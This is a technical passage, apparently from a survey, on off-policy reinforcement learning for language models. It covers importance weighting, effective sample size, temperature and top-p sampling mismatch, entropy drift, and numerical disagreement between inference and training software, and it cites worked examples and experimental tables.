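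The paper calls these the first non-vacuous guarantees for long responses, but all of its bounds at 4,096 tokens exceed 1, the largest possible reward. With a bound of 4.1, the theory guarantees improvement only if the surrogate predicts a gain of more than 4.1, and no true gain can exceed 1. At the same δ, the classical bound falls below 1 only for responses of about 100 tokens or fewer, and the T^1.5 bound does so only for responses under about 380 tokens.

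The actual error can be small even when the bound is large, because the bounds cover the worst arrangement of rewards and differences, which training may never encounter. Under the normal model, whole-response weights would still have an effective sample fraction of 44% at 4,096 tokens if every token had a divergence of 0.0001. Li and Liu consider the single-token bias tolerable when it comes only from the trainer's own updates, which clipping can restrain, but not when the sampling and training software also disagree substantially.

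All the bounds depend on the largest divergence between the policies at any token, rather than the average. A context that appears once in a million responses adds almost nothing to the average divergence, even if the policies disagree completely there. The paper therefore proposes leaving out any response that contains a token whose divergence exceeds the limit. This filtering can't establish the guarantee by itself, because the theorem requires the limit to hold in every context the model could reach, including those absent from the batch.

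### When the optimum survives a biased update

*Anatomy of Off-Policy Policy Gradient* (Cao, Yuan and Xie, 2026) calls an update consistent if its average is zero at the optimal policy, so that it doesn't systematically push the policy away once training reaches the optimum. Consistency is weaker than unbiasedness, because a consistent update may point in the wrong direction at every other policy. The paper considers updates that give each response a single weight and subtract a baseline that depends only on the prompt.

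One paper proves that, without a KL penalty, a consistent update must use weights proportional to the whole-response ratio at the optimum, at least for sampled responses whose reward differs from the baseline. Equal weights generally don't meet this condition. The result doesn't directly cover GRPO's loss, which gives each token a different weight.

A KL penalty opens another route. If training maximises the reward minus β times the divergence from a reference model π_ref, the optimal policy π* gives each response a probability proportional to π_ref·exp(r/β). Rearranging gives

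r − β · log(π*/π_ref) = the same constant for every response

The left-hand side is the response's penalised reward. At the optimum, every response has the same penalised reward, so subtracting the group's average gives each one an advantage of zero, whichever policy generated it. For example, suppose β = 1 and two responses have rewards of 1 and 0 and equal probabilities under the reference model. The optimal policy chooses them 73% and 27% of the time, and both have a penalised reward of 0.62.

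This explains how an update with no importance weights can still have the correct fixed point, though that point is the optimum of the penalised objective. The argument requires the penalty to be part of the advantage, but DeepSeek's version of GRPO adds it to the loss as a separate term. The guarantee for finite data also requires the behaviour policy to cover every policy that training might consider. If the baseline is shifted by a constant, the behaviour policy only needs to cover the policy used for comparison.

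### Using the effective sample size during training

A trainer can calculate the effective sample size of a batch before updating on it. In *Stable Asynchrony*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B on competition mathematics with a sampler up to ten updates behind the trainer. They used no KL penalty and weighted each response by its whole-response ratio, capped at 8. The effective sample size collapsed first, then the divergence between sampler and trainer rose sharply and accuracy dropped sharply. They saw the same order on school mathematics and arithmetic puzzles.

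VCPO treats the effective sample size as the actual batch size. A common rule for Adam-family optimisers scales the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, so VCPO multiplies the learning rate by the square root of the batch's effective sample fraction, relative to the fraction in on-policy training. If the fraction falls to a quarter of its on-policy value, the learning rate is halved. VCPO calculates the fraction from the uncapped ratios, so capping can't hide a low effective sample size. It also chooses the baseline that minimises the variance of the weighted gradient.

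| Test | Updates behind | Accuracy, synchronous | Accuracy, VCPO | GPU hours, synchronous | GPU hours, VCPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown (arithmetic puzzles) | 10 | 38.4% | 41.9% | 143.2 | 89.6 |
| MATH-500 | 10 | 72.0% | 71.6% | 134.4 | 92.8 |
| AIME 2025, with tools | 2 | 26.7% | 27.8% | 420.2 | 168.9 |

Training also remained stable when the sampler was 128 updates behind. A shorter step limits the harm from a bad batch but doesn't change the step's direction, and the cap still leaves some bias. In these tests, controlling the variance was enough to match synchronous training.

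*Target-ESS Tempered Policy Optimization (TETPO)* (2026) changes the weights instead of the step. It raises each whole-response ratio to a power α between 0 and 1, chosen for each prompt's group to reach a target effective sample size. In the normal model, a 50% target would require α = 0.53 for 1,000-token responses and 0.26 for 4,000-token ones. The weighted batch then represents a compromise between the two policies, which moves closer to the behaviour policy as responses get longer.

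Other methods calculate the effective sample size from single-token ratios. This figure doesn't fall with length, so in the earlier example it stays at 99.8% while the whole-response figure drops to 0.005%. It can detect a large disagreement between sampler and trainer, but not many small ones that add up along a response. Li, Zhou and Lan copy new weights to the sampler whenever the single-token figure falls below one half. On Qwen3-1.7B, training with single-token weights began to depart from on-policy training at the step where the figure crossed that threshold. By step 30, the model was 152 times as far from an on-policy model, measured by KL divergence, as two on-policy models were from each other. Their method kept the distance within a factor of two of that between two on-policy models.

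Fakoor, Aubry and colleagues (2026) replace the fixed clipping range with the token-level fraction e in *Let the Batch Decide, On- or Off-Policy*. Their method, P3O, caps every token's weight at e and adds a penalty of strength 1 − e that pulls the model towards the sampler's policy. They tested it on Qwen3-8B-Base with 8-bit arithmetic in the sampler and 16-bit in the trainer. GRPO and P3O peaked at nearly the same training reward, 0.542 and 0.550. GRPO's reward then fell, staying below 0.1 from step 27, while P3O's stayed above 0.49 up to step 35. GRPO had no separate correction for the difference in precision, and they ran each configuration only once.

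P3O did less well against GRPO in a test of the clipping range alone. On Qwen3-4B-Base, it scored between the best and worst of three GRPO clipping ranges on all five benchmarks. Fakoor and colleagues also note that the effective sample size, e, measures how unequal the ratios are, not how far they are from 1, so e would still be 1 if every ratio were 0.5. When they sampled Qwen3-4B-Thinking-2507 at a temperature of 0.6, both methods collapsed. The sampler had recorded its probabilities before applying the temperature, so neither the ratios nor the effective sample size reflected the change.

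## What do temperature and top-p sampling change?

Temperature changes token probabilities by a fixed rule, so a trainer that knows the temperature can calculate the importance ratio exactly. Let z_a be the logit of token a and π(a) its probability at temperature 1. A sampler at temperature T draws tokens from

μ(a) = exp(z_a/T) / Σ_b exp(z_b/T) = π(a)^(1/T) / Z, with Z = Σ_b π(b)^(1/T)

and the ratio is therefore

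w(a) = π(a)/μ(a) = Z · π(a)^(1 − 1/T)

Below a temperature of 1 the exponent is negative, so the least likely tokens get the largest weights, while above 1 the most likely tokens do. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, their weights are 0.92, 1.09 and 1.43 at a temperature of 0.8, and 1.07, 0.95 and 0.79 at 1.2. Z depends on the text so far, so the trainer has to calculate it at every position.

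Mild cooling does little harm, but strong cooling can make the weights almost useless. The average squared weight is Z · Σ π(a)^(2 − 1/T). At a temperature of 0.5 the exponent is zero, so every token in the vocabulary adds 1 to the sum, however unlikely it is, and a vocabulary may have 150,000 tokens. Suppose the model gives one token a probability of 99.9% and spreads the remaining 0.1% evenly over 150,000 others. The effective sample fraction is then 90% at a temperature of 0.8, 0.4% at 0.6 and 0.0007% at 0.5.

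Positivity still formally holds in this example. At a temperature of 0.6, however, the sampler picks one of the alternatives only about once in 280 million draws, and that token then has a weight of about 282,000. An ordinary batch contains none of these tokens, so the update leaves them out.

### Which temperature should the learner use?

A trainer that samples at temperature T can also compute the learner's probabilities at T. The two distributions then match, so the temperature causes no bias, but the objective becomes the model's success rate when sampled at T. On the earlier toy prompt with four responses, using a temperature of 0.5 for both means that training improves the 25% success rate instead of the 35% one. The average push on the logit of D, the rare correct response, also falls from 0.033 to 0.010. Using the same temperature for both makes sense if users will also receive responses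 sampled at T.

Alternatively, the learner can stay at temperature 1 and weight each token or response by w, which preserves the original objective. The sampler must then record the tempered probabilities, but some software records the untempered ones by default.

If the sampler uses a temperature other than 1 but the trainer computes the learner's probabilities at temperature 1 and leaves out the importance weights, the update optimizes expected reward at neither temperature. *Exploring Multi-Temperature Strategies for Token- and Rollout-Level Control in RLVR* (Zhuang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) used a sampler with a higher temperature on uncertain tokens, and compared a learner evaluated at the sampling temperature with one kept at a fixed temperature. The learner that matched the sampling temperature performed better and trained more stably, particularly early on.

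Wang, Steeves and Liu (2026), in *A Sign Law for Entropy Drift under Sampler Mismatch in RLVR*, work out which way the uncorrected update drifts. They follow the model's entropy, which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens and low when it concentrates on a few. Suppose every advantage contains the same constant c. Under exact sampling, the constant has no effect on the average update, for the same reason that a baseline has none. Under another sampler, it moves the logits by

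η · c · (μ − π)

where η is the learning rate. A positive constant pulls the model towards the sampler and a negative one pushes it away. A cool sampler favours the tokens the model already prefers, so a positive constant lowers entropy and a negative one raises it. With a temperature above 1, both directions reverse. On the toy prompt at a temperature of 0.5, a constant of 1 pushes A's logit up by 0.185 and the other three down, before the learning rate is applied. A is a wrong answer, and it gains from a constant that has nothing to do with its reward.

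GRPO's advantages add up to zero within a group, but their average per token can still be nonzero because many trainers give every token equal weight in the loss, so long responses count for more. If a correct response has 500 tokens and an advantage of +0.5, and a wrong one has 1,500 tokens and an advantage of −0.5, the average advantage per token is −0.25. Wrong responses tend to be longer, so this effect raises entropy under a cool sampler.

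In Wang and colleagues' experiments on a 2-billion-parameter model, when the trainer counted over-length responses as failures, the per-token average was negative and entropy rose under truncated sampling. When the trainer left those responses out of the loss, the average was positive and entropy fell under truncated sampling. The entropy gap between the two rules reversed at a temperature of 1.2, as the theory predicts, and shrank to 2–4% of its size when the learner used the sampler's distribution.

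### Groups sampled at several temperatures

Some methods sample responses to the same prompt at different temperatures to get both reliable and unusual attempts. GRPO then compares each response with an average that combines the success rates at those temperatures.

Suppose a group contains four responses sampled at a low temperature, three of them correct, and four sampled at a high temperature, one of them correct. The group's average reward is 0.5, so each correct response has an advantage of +0.5 and each wrong one −0.5. The average advantage is +0.25 for the low-temperature responses and −0.25 for the high-temperature ones. If the trainer compared each response only with others sampled at the same temperature, a correct response would have an advantage of +0.25 at the low temperature and +0.75 at the high one. The shared baseline therefore raises the advantage of every low-temperature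 response by 0.25 and lowers that of every high-temperature response by the same amount, including the correct answer that is rare at that temperature.

*TGRL* (Lin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) derives the general rule for how a shared baseline shifts advantages when a group mixes responses sampled at two temperatures. Here m_cool and m_hot are the average rewards at the cooler and hotter temperatures, and α is the share of the group sampled at the cooler one. The shared baseline adds (1 − α)(m_cool − m_hot) to every cool response's advantage and subtracts α(m_cool − m_hot) from every hot response's advantage. Dividing by the group's standard deviation rescales both terms.

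These shifts are constants of the kind that cause drift. Suppose the model opens its responses with phrasing P 60% of the time and Q otherwise, and the choice has no effect on correctness. A sampler at temperature 0.5 chooses P 69% of the time, and one at temperature 2 chooses it 55% of the time. If the samplers' success rates are 75% and 25%, as in the group above, a correct update would not change how often the model chooses P.

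| Treatment | Average push on P's logit | What the update as a whole estimates |
|---|---|---|
| Shared baseline, no weights | +0.018 | No intended objective, with extra credit for the more accurate temperature |
| One baseline per temperature, no weights | 0 | No intended objective, because responses still come from the wrong distributions |
| Shared baseline, mixture weights on whole responses | 0 | The gradient at temperature 1 |

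The extra push toward a sharper distribution may happen to help. If lowering the temperature makes the model more accurate, the true gradient often sharpens the distribution too. But the size of the push depends on the temperatures the developers chose, and the push also affects features that don't change the reward, such as phrasing.

Using a separate baseline for each temperature removes the push, but each baseline averages fewer responses and is noisier. If a temperature has only one response, that response's advantage is always zero. Mixture weights are easier to calculate here than for a batch from several model versions, because one pass through the model gives the logits for every temperature. They still have high variance on long responses, as any whole-response weight does. Single-token ratios are enough to remove the drift, because they make the constant's effect average to zero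 after any prefix, but they do not remove the prefix bias.

In *Temperature as a Meta-Policy*, Dang, Lan and colleagues (2026) choose one temperature per training step and evaluate the learner at that temperature, so their groups never mix sources. Their method learns which temperatures to choose by checking which would have made the high-advantage responses more likely. The objective therefore changes from step to step but is consistent within each step.

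Zhuang and colleagues mix temperatures within a group and calculate the advantages over the whole group. On a model with 1.5 billion parameters, a mixture of 1.0, 1.1, 1.2, 1.3 and 1.4 improved about as quickly as the fastest single temperature and passed it at step 95. When they kept one sampler at 1.0 and moved the other four to between 1.8 and 2.1, the result matched training at 1.0 alone. With the four between 2.8 and 3.1, accuracy fell only from 0.56 to 0.51. These results show that training on mixed groups can still work when some samplers use very high temperatures, but they don't isolate the effect of the shared baseline, because the study didn't test separate baselines or mixture weights for comparison.

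Lin and colleagues sample one response per prompt at temperature 0.3 and three at 1.2. They use all four rewards for the baseline but only the three responses sampled at 1.2 for the gradient, and they also compute the learner's probabilities at 1.2. They treat the shift caused by the shared baseline as a useful signal of how much exploration helps on each prompt. However, the reward of the 0.3 response doesn't depend on the other three responses, so by the baseline argument, including it has no average effect on the gradient when sampler and learner match. Including it can still change how strongly each prompt counts, through the division by the standard deviation.

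Mixed groups raised the average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 67.0% to 68.2% for a model with 14 billion parameters and from 66.2% to 67.8% for one with 32 billion. The scores rose further, to 69.4% and 70.2%, when the method also gave more credit to tokens whose probabilities depend strongly on temperature.

The temperature can also change within a response. *Beyond Surface Alignment* (Yang, 2026) starts with a high temperature and lowers it as the response gets longer. It treats the resulting mismatch as off-policy and corrects for it with truncated importance ratios.

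### Top-p and top-k exclude tokens altogether

Top-p and top-k keep a set S of the most likely tokens and rescale their probabilities to sum to one. If π(S) is the total probability of the kept tokens, then μ(a) = π(a)/π(S) inside S and zero outside it. The importance ratio inside S is

w(a) = π(a)/μ(a) = π(S)

The weight π(S) is the same for every token the sampler could have drawn at that position. Tokens outside S are never drawn, so there are no samples of them to weight. On the toy prompt, top-p of 0.9 drops D, and the sampler succeeds 31.6% of the time. Multiplying by π(S) = 0.95 gives 30%, which is still below the true 35% because D is missing.

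Truncation rules out a larger share of longer responses. If the excluded tokens have a total probability of 0.1% at each position, the truncated sampler can't produce 63% of the 1,000-token responses that the full model would write, or 98% of the 4,000-token ones.

Truncation also causes the same entropy drift as cooling. Exact token ratios barely reduce this drift because they only multiply it by π(S), the probability that the untruncated policy gives to the tokens truncation keeps. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the ratios left 98% of the drift. Exact ratios can, however, completely remove the drift caused by cooling, because a cooled sampler still gives every token some probability.

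One remedy is to apply the same truncation to the learner. *DeepSeek-V3.2* stores the set S of tokens kept at each position, called the sampling mask, and applies it to the learner during training. The trainer sets the logits of all excluded tokens to minus infinity and recalculates the probabilities (*Stale but Stable*, 2026). The learner's probability for each kept token a becomes π(a)/π(S), so the learner and the sampler have the same support and constants in the advantage no longer cause drift.

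As with a tied temperature, this changes the objective, so training improves the truncated model. It doesn't directly raise or lower the probability of an excluded token at that position, even if that token would have led to a better answer. The mask also comes from the version of the model that wrote the response, so after several updates it may not match the current model's top-p set.

DeepSeek wanted to keep truncation because it prevents extremely unlikely tokens from becoming training targets. It reports that top-p sampling with the stored mask preserved language consistency, meaning the model did not switch languages within a response. This is plausible because words from another language usually have low probability in the middle of a sentence. But the report gives no figures, and training on reasoning and agent tasks also included a reward for language consistency, so the mask's own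 contribution is unclear.

There is better evidence that the mask improves accuracy. Wang and colleagues continued training a 9-billion-parameter reasoning model with top-k of 20 and top-p of 0.95. After ten steps, a learner restricted to the sampled tokens scored 8.8 points higher on held-out problems than an uncorrected one. Shifting the baseline so that the advantages averaged zero per token gained 8.2 points. Neither change made a difference under exact sampling. But the adjusted baseline is a weaker remedy, because in 100-step runs on the smaller model it only delayed a runaway rise in entropy that exact sampling avoided.

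The simpler solution is to turn truncation off. *Stale but Stable* samples at temperature 1 with no top-p or top-k limit, so every token remains possible.

### Cooling a sampler that is out of date

*Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner* found a case where a deliberate mismatch between sampler and learner helps, although the results so far suggest matching them as closely as possible. In its experiments, the sampler's weights stay fixed for many learner updates, and each token is weighted by its importance ratio, capped at 2. The sampler draws at temperature 0.8 while the learner stays at 1, and the ratios use the sampler's tempered probabilities.

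The main tests trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on GSM8K, which contains school mathematics problems, for 300 updates. When the sampler received new weights every 96 updates, training was stable at temperatures of 1 and 0.8. With 192 updates between refreshes, all three runs at temperature 1 reached about 81% accuracy and then collapsed between steps 185 and 190, just before the sampler's next refresh. They ended at 61%, 59% and 47%. The three runs at 0.8 ended at 85%, 86% and 86%. A fourth run with both sampler and learner at 0.8 was also stable and ended at 84%. At 0.9, accuracy dipped once to 70% and recovered.

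The table gives the average accuracy over the last five evaluations, for the two random seeds that all the settings shared.

| Sampler temperature | Learning rate | Updates between refreshes | Runs that collapsed | Final accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
| 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 96 | 0 of 2 | 86.1% |
| 1.0 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 192 | 2 of 2 | 60.5% |
| 0.8 | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 192 | 0 of 2 | 85.7% |
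| 1.0 | 1.5 × 10⁻⁶ | 192 | 0 of 2 | 82.4% |
| 1.0 | 1 × 10⁻⁶ | 192 | 0 of 2 | 78.9% |

The runs in the last two rows test whether cooling merely slows learning. Lower learning rates also prevented the collapse, but the models learned less in the same number of updates. Cooling doubled the safe interval in this test without reducing final accuracy.

The paper's explanation is that a low-temperature sampler mostly draws tokens to which the learner already gives high probability, and the ratios for those tokens change more slowly as training continues. At step 110, the KL divergence between learner and sampler was about 0.05 to 0.06 per token with the lowered temperature and 0.12 to 0.13 without it. Training also tends to concentrate the model's probability on fewer tokens, so the old model sampled at a lower temperature may resemble the new model more closely than the old model does unadjusted.

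In experiments on Qwen2.5-Math-7B with a refresh every 192 updates, the uncooled run deteriorated at step 120 and the cooled run at step 180. These results led to the prediction that an interval of 144 updates would be too long without cooling but safe with it. On both seeds, the uncooled run deteriorated before the first refresh and the cooled run did not, as predicted. The cooled runs ended at 92% and 93%, and the uncooled runs at 68% and 81%.

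The results from the second cycle were less clear. One cooled run became unstable from step 230 and recovered only after the refresh at step 288. Averaged over the last five evaluations, that run scored 81.6% and the matching uncooled run scored 81.8%. The prediction about the first refresh held, but training that stays stable through one refresh may still become unstable before the next.

Cooling failed or did not help in several other settings:

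- With 288 updates between refreshes, the 1.5B model deteriorated at every temperature tested. The decline began at step 190 without cooling, 250 at a temperature of 0.8, 190 to 200 at 0.7 and 300 at 0.6.
- On MATH, a harder set of problems, with a doubled learning rate and the same interval, two cooled runs declined gradually to 41% and 39%. The uncooled runs collapsed, and ended at 0% and 59%. A run at 0.6 deteriorated earlier than either and ended at 22%.
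- On MATH with the normal learning rate and an interval of 192, no run deteriorated and cooling made no clear difference.
- Without importance weights, all three cooled runs on GSM8K collapsed, even with a refresh every 96 updates.
- A controller that raised the temperature when too many groups had identical rewards reached 1.05, and its run collapsed to 19%.

All these runs used one family of models and mathematics problems only.

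Other work has found low temperatures harmful when the sampler is up to date. NVIDIA's *Scaling Up RL* (2025) used a temperature of 1.2 and found that a high temperature delays the loss of entropy but doesn't prevent it. According to *Cool the Sampler, Not the Learner*, the NVIDIA experiments were unstable early on at 0.6, and slower but more stable at 1.2. Sampling at a low temperature tends to produce similar responses, which leaves fewer differences within a group to learn from. This is a drawback however old the sampler is, while the slower drift that comes with a low temperature helps only when the sampler is old.

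Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *On-Policy Supervised Fine-Tuning for Efficient Reasoning*, found that both low and high sampling temperatures harmed training. Their method trains only on correct responses below a length limit, with no baseline. At temperatures of 0.3 and 0.6, the responses became too short and accuracy fell or collapsed. At 1.2 and 1.5, the loss rose steadily and training never stabilised. They attribute both failures to off-policy sampling, and the sign law may explain how this happens. Every response in the update has a positive weight, so sampling at a low temperature pulls the model towards a sharper distribution, while sampling at a high temperature pulls it towards a flatter one. This effect repeats each round because the new samples come from the updated model.

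Low temperatures don't always cause instability, though. In Lin and colleagues' comparison, ordinary GRPO finished only 0.5 points lower at a temperature of 0.3 than at 1.2 on the 14-billion-parameter model, and 1.1 points lower on the 32-billion-parameter model.

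## What if the recorded probabilities are wrong?

The weights in the previous sections require the probability with which the sampler drew each token. But the sampler may log probabilities from a different distribution than the one it draws from, or the trainer may recompute the probability with software that gives a different result.

### Raw and processed log-probabilities

vLLM, a widely used program for generating responses, can return log-probabilities in two forms. Raw values come straight from the model's output, and processed values include the temperature and any top-k or top-p limit. The user guide for the current engine, vLLM V1, gives raw values as the default. Unless someone changes the setting, a trainer that samples at a temperature of 0.5 therefore receives the probabilities for a temperature of 1.

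The resulting error depends on the learner's temperature. If the learner stays at temperature 1, the correct weight for response D on the earlier toy prompt is 0.05/0.0068 = 7.3, but using the raw log's probability gives 0.05/0.05 = 1. Every other response also gets a weight of 1, so the weights correct none of the temperature bias.

If the learner also uses temperature 0.5, the two distributions match and every weight should be 1. Dividing by the raw logged probabilities instead gives D a weight of 0.0068/0.05 = 0.14 and A, a wrong answer, a weight of 0.685/0.5 = 1.37. The weighted batch then represents a sampler at a temperature of one third, whose success rate is 17% instead of 25%.

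Correct weights average 1 over the sampler's draws, so a trainer can check the average. In the second case the average is 1.17, which reveals the error, but in the first it is exactly 1, so the check misses the error there.

*vLLM V0 to V1* (2026) describes this error in PipelineRL, a training system that needed processed values but began to receive raw ones after an upgrade. Switching to processed values brought the average ratio back to almost exactly 1, but entropy and reward still differed from the old version's. Matching the old results also required changes to caching, scheduling, how new weights were loaded during generation, and the precision of the model's final layer. Caching matters because the sampler saves its computations for text that several requests share, and if it reuses them after a weight update, part of the calculation comes from the old model.

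Li, Zhou and Lan note that errors can also arise when the sampler sends the trainer text instead of token IDs, because the trainer may split the text into different tokens from the ones the sampler drew. Sending the token IDs avoids this.

### Why identical weights give different probabilities

Even with correct logs, the two programs can compute different probabilities for the same token because they round numbers. Many models use BF16, a 16-bit format with only two or three significant digits. Between 16 and 32, the numbers it can store are 0.125 apart. If the two programs round the same logit in this range in opposite directions, their results differ by 0.125, which changes the token's odds by 13%.

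Rounding also makes the order of addition matter. With three significant digits, adding 1000 + 4 + 4 from left to right gives 1000, because rounding removes each 4. Adding the two 4s first gives 1010. A GPU splits long sums into pieces, and the order in which it combines them depends on the kernel.

*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning via a Zero-Mismatch Reference* (2026) identifies two reasons the order of addition can differ. Samplers use kernels built for fast generation, which training software can't always use. A single kernel may also add in a different order when the batch size, the number of requests it processes together, changes. Willison (2025), summarising a post by Thinking Machines Lab, gives changing batch sizes as the main reason a model service can answer the same prompt differently. Zhang, Ding and colleagues list two further causes, the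 number of GPUs that share a layer and the type of GPU.

Small rounding differences can have much larger effects in a mixture-of-experts model. Each layer contains many subnetworks, called experts, and a router sends each token to the few with the highest scores. If two experts have nearly equal scores, rounding can change which one the router picks, which affects every later layer.

In *Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, Yu, Zhao and colleagues recorded which experts both programs chose at 6,000 positions in responses from Qwen1.5-MoE-A2.7B. This model has 24 layers and uses four routed experts per layer. On average, the programs chose different sets of experts in 3.7 layers, and they agreed in every layer at only 8% of positions. The table compares the log-probabilities of likely next tokens, with a dense model (one without experts) as the control.

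| Model and routing at the current position | Standard deviation of the difference | Differences above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Dense model | 0.079 | 0.003% |
| Mixture of experts, same experts in every layer | 0.240 | 4.5% |
| Mixture of experts, different experts in some layer | 0.343 | 10.4% |

Different routing at the current position explains only part of the gap, since the spread is three times the dense model's even where the routes match. Different routing earlier in the text may explain some of the rest, but only 0.25% of tokens followed text in which every recorded route matched between the programs, which is too few to test this.

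### How large is the disagreement?

Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) compared vLLM with FSDP, a training program, on the dense model Qwen2.5-32B. With identical weights, vLLM gave some tokens a probability of 1 and FSDP gave the same tokens a probability of 0. The team changed vLLM to return the probabilities it actually sampled from and to compute its final layer in 32-bit precision. Both changes helped, but the two programs' probabilities still differed.

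The largest gap varies with the setting. In the slides *On the Rollout-Training Mismatch In Modern RL Systems*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) report a maximum of about 0.4 for a model with half a billion parameters on school mathematics. It rose to about 1.0 when the sampler used 8-bit integers. The maximum was also larger for longer responses and when the two programs differed more in how they divided the model among GPUs. Some of the length effect arises because a longer response has more tokens, and so more chances of a large gap.

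A token can distort the update if its probability is near 1 in the sampler and near 0 in the trainer. The gradient on a sampled token's logit is its advantage times (1 − π), where π is the token's probability in the trainer. This gradient would be close to zero if π were near 1, but at π ≈ 0 it is nearly the full advantage. Multiplying by the importance weight π/μ, where μ is the token's probability in the sampler, removes nearly all of this gradient because the weight is also close to 0. The weight cannot make up for missing samples of tokens that are likely at that position under the trainer but that the sampler almost never draws.

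Yu and colleagues found a simpler pattern by measuring the mismatch in log-odds, log(p/(1 − p)), instead of probabilities. Let ε be the trainer's log-odds for a token minus the sampler's. The importance ratio is then

w = π + (1 − π) · exp(ε)

The size of ε hardly depends on how confident the model is, but its effect on the ratio does. At ε = 5, the ratio is 2.5 for a token to which the trainer gives a probability π of 0.99, and 134 for a token with π = 0.1. At ε = −5, the ratios are 0.99 and 0.11. The ratio can grow without limit as ε increases, but it never falls below π.

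Across about 12 million tokens per model, the shift exceeded 1 in either direction for 1.1% of tokens in the mixture-of-experts model and 0.03% in the dense one. The largest shifts were 19.4 and 2.1, respectively. In a mixture-of-experts model that had already had some reinforcement learning, tokens with ratios above 1 accounted for 99.96% of the variance of the ratios. To reduce this variance, Yu and colleagues limit large positive shifts with calibrated truncation.

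### Can the mismatch alone make training collapse?

Liu, Li and colleagues (2025) saw four GRPO runs on Qwen3-14B-Base collapse after learning stably at first. The runs that made only one update per batch collapsed too, and the usual fixes did not help, so the researchers suspected the software. But runs can collapse for many reasons, and the researchers did not compare these with an otherwise identical run without the probability mismatch.

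*Diagnosing Training-Inference Mismatch* makes that comparison possible with VeXact, a sampler whose probabilities match the trainer's to the last bit. VeXact shares the trainer's model code, and its kernels add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. The first test used REINFORCE, the plain policy gradient with one update per batch, on the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3-30B-A3B. With vLLM, the training reward fell from 0.574 to 0.255 after step 280, and the score on competition problems fell from 0.293 to 0.067. With VeXact, training stayed stable, the reward reached 0.753 and the competition score reached 0.534. This is strong evidence that the mismatch can cause a collapse by itself, at least in mathematics.

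Further tests used GRPO on the dense model Qwen3-1.7B, with two choices for the ratio's denominator.

| Sampler | Denominator | Training reward |
|---|---|---|
| VeXact | Same from either program | Stayed around 0.93 |
| vLLM | Recomputed by the trainer | Fell from 0.87 to 0.40 by step 650, partly recovered, then collapsed to near zero after step 1,665 |
| vLLM | Logged by the sampler | Fell to about 0.4 |

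VeXact also remained stable with two other random seeds. A recomputed denominator leaves the mismatch out of the ratio. The usual KL divergence estimates therefore stayed close to those of the VeXact run for the first 700 steps, even though the reward was already falling. The mismatch changed the loss more for tokens with negative advantages than for tokens with positive ones, so it did not act like noise that averages out.

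The run with logged probabilities failed even though its denominator was correct. The VeXact paper attributes this to the gradient, which is computed for the trainer's version of the model. An update that improves the trainer's probabilities may not improve the sampler's responses. Over the first ten steps on a school mathematics dataset, 17.3% of token probabilities moved in the opposite direction to their advantage, compared with none under VeXact. Yao and colleagues also suggest that a logged denominator can put the ratio outside the clipping range before the first update, so clipping removes tokens it should keep.

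Weighting can still work in these conditions. A run that truncated token weights and removed responses with a large total mismatch closely followed the VeXact run. But the thresholds are hard to choose without a matched run to compare against.

### Does the mismatch grow during training?

If the sampler has old weights, the ratio contains both a software difference and the trainer's own progress. Li, Zhou and Lan separate them by running the sampler's weights through the training software as well. If π_old is the resulting probability,

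log(π/μ) = log(π/π_old) + log(π_old/μ)

The first term is the policy lag, which comes from updates to the model, and the second is the numerical discrepancy between the programs. In 40-step runs with an 8-bit floating-point sampler, the discrepancy stayed at about 0.02 per token. Over a long response it added up to about 8.9, which changes the whole-response ratio by a factor of roughly 7,000.

A constant discrepancy can still bias every update in the same direction. The expected advantage at each token is usually positive on the way to a correct answer and negative after a mistake. The update therefore moves the model towards the sampler's numerical errors in the first case and away from them in the second, by the rule for entropy drift in the previous section. With the 8-bit sampler, uncorrected training on arithmetic puzzles ended at 26.4% accuracy, far below that of on-policy training.

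Score centering, which Marek and Ryabinin proposed in 2026, removes this drift by subtracting the sampler's average value of ∇log π at each position. It restored accuracy to the on-policy level of 46.5%, while truncated single-token weights reached 43.2%. The method requires the sampler's probabilities for many possible tokens, not only the one it drew. Li, Zhou and Lan stored probabilities for the 128 most likely tokens.

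*Beyond Precision* (2026) disputes that the discrepancy is a fixed property of the software. Its experiments link the size of the discrepancy to the model's current weights and show that smaller updates can suppress it. These results may be compatible with those of Li, Zhou and Lan, who deliberately measured short runs that had not collapsed. A discrepancy that stays constant for 40 steps could still grow over several hundred.

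### Remove the mismatch or weight for it?

The most complete remedy is to match every operation between inference and training. *No More Train-Inference Mismatch* reports bit-for-bit agreement between vLLM and the training library TorchTitan, after vLLM's developers checked every kernel in the model's forward calculation and wrote matching gradient calculations for vLLM's specialised operations. Deterministic kernels can also be slow: in one test in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, a Thinking Machines Lab post, they increased the time for a task from 26 seconds to 42.

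Changing the number format takes less work. FP16 uses as many bits as BF16 and stores numbers eight times more finely, but has a smaller range. Very small gradients can round to zero, so the trainer multiplies the loss by a large factor before calculating gradients, then divides the gradients by the same factor. *Defeating the Training-Inference Mismatch via FP16* (2025) notes that this requires changing only a few lines in common training software. Using the same format in the trainer and sampler also helps when that format is coarse. LMSYS's *Unified FP8* (2025) reports that using 8-bit arithmetic in both removed the inconsistency caused by 8-bit rounding in the sampler alone.

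Neither format guarantees that the sampler and trainer will choose the same experts. *Stabilizing MoE Reinforcement Learning by Aligning Training and Inference Routers* (2025) introduced routing replay, in which the sampler records its expert choices and the trainer uses the same experts while still computing gradients for the router. Replay made the two programs' probabilities agree more closely and training more stable. The recorded choices take up storage, and after several updates they may differ from those the current model would make.

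Some teams combine these methods. *Avalon-M1* (2026) used the same engine and the same set of weights for sampling and training, with 32-bit logits for both, and also used routing replay. It kept generating responses during updates, so some responses still came from older weights.

Weighting can correct for that staleness, which matched kernels cannot remove. It also lets developers keep a fast but less precise sampler. In Yao and colleagues' tests on a 32-billion-parameter model, 8-bit sampling with truncated importance weights performed as well as 16-bit sampling with the same weighting, and better than 16-bit sampling without it. On a 1.5-billion-parameter model, where the mismatch was small, weighting did not always help but did no harm.

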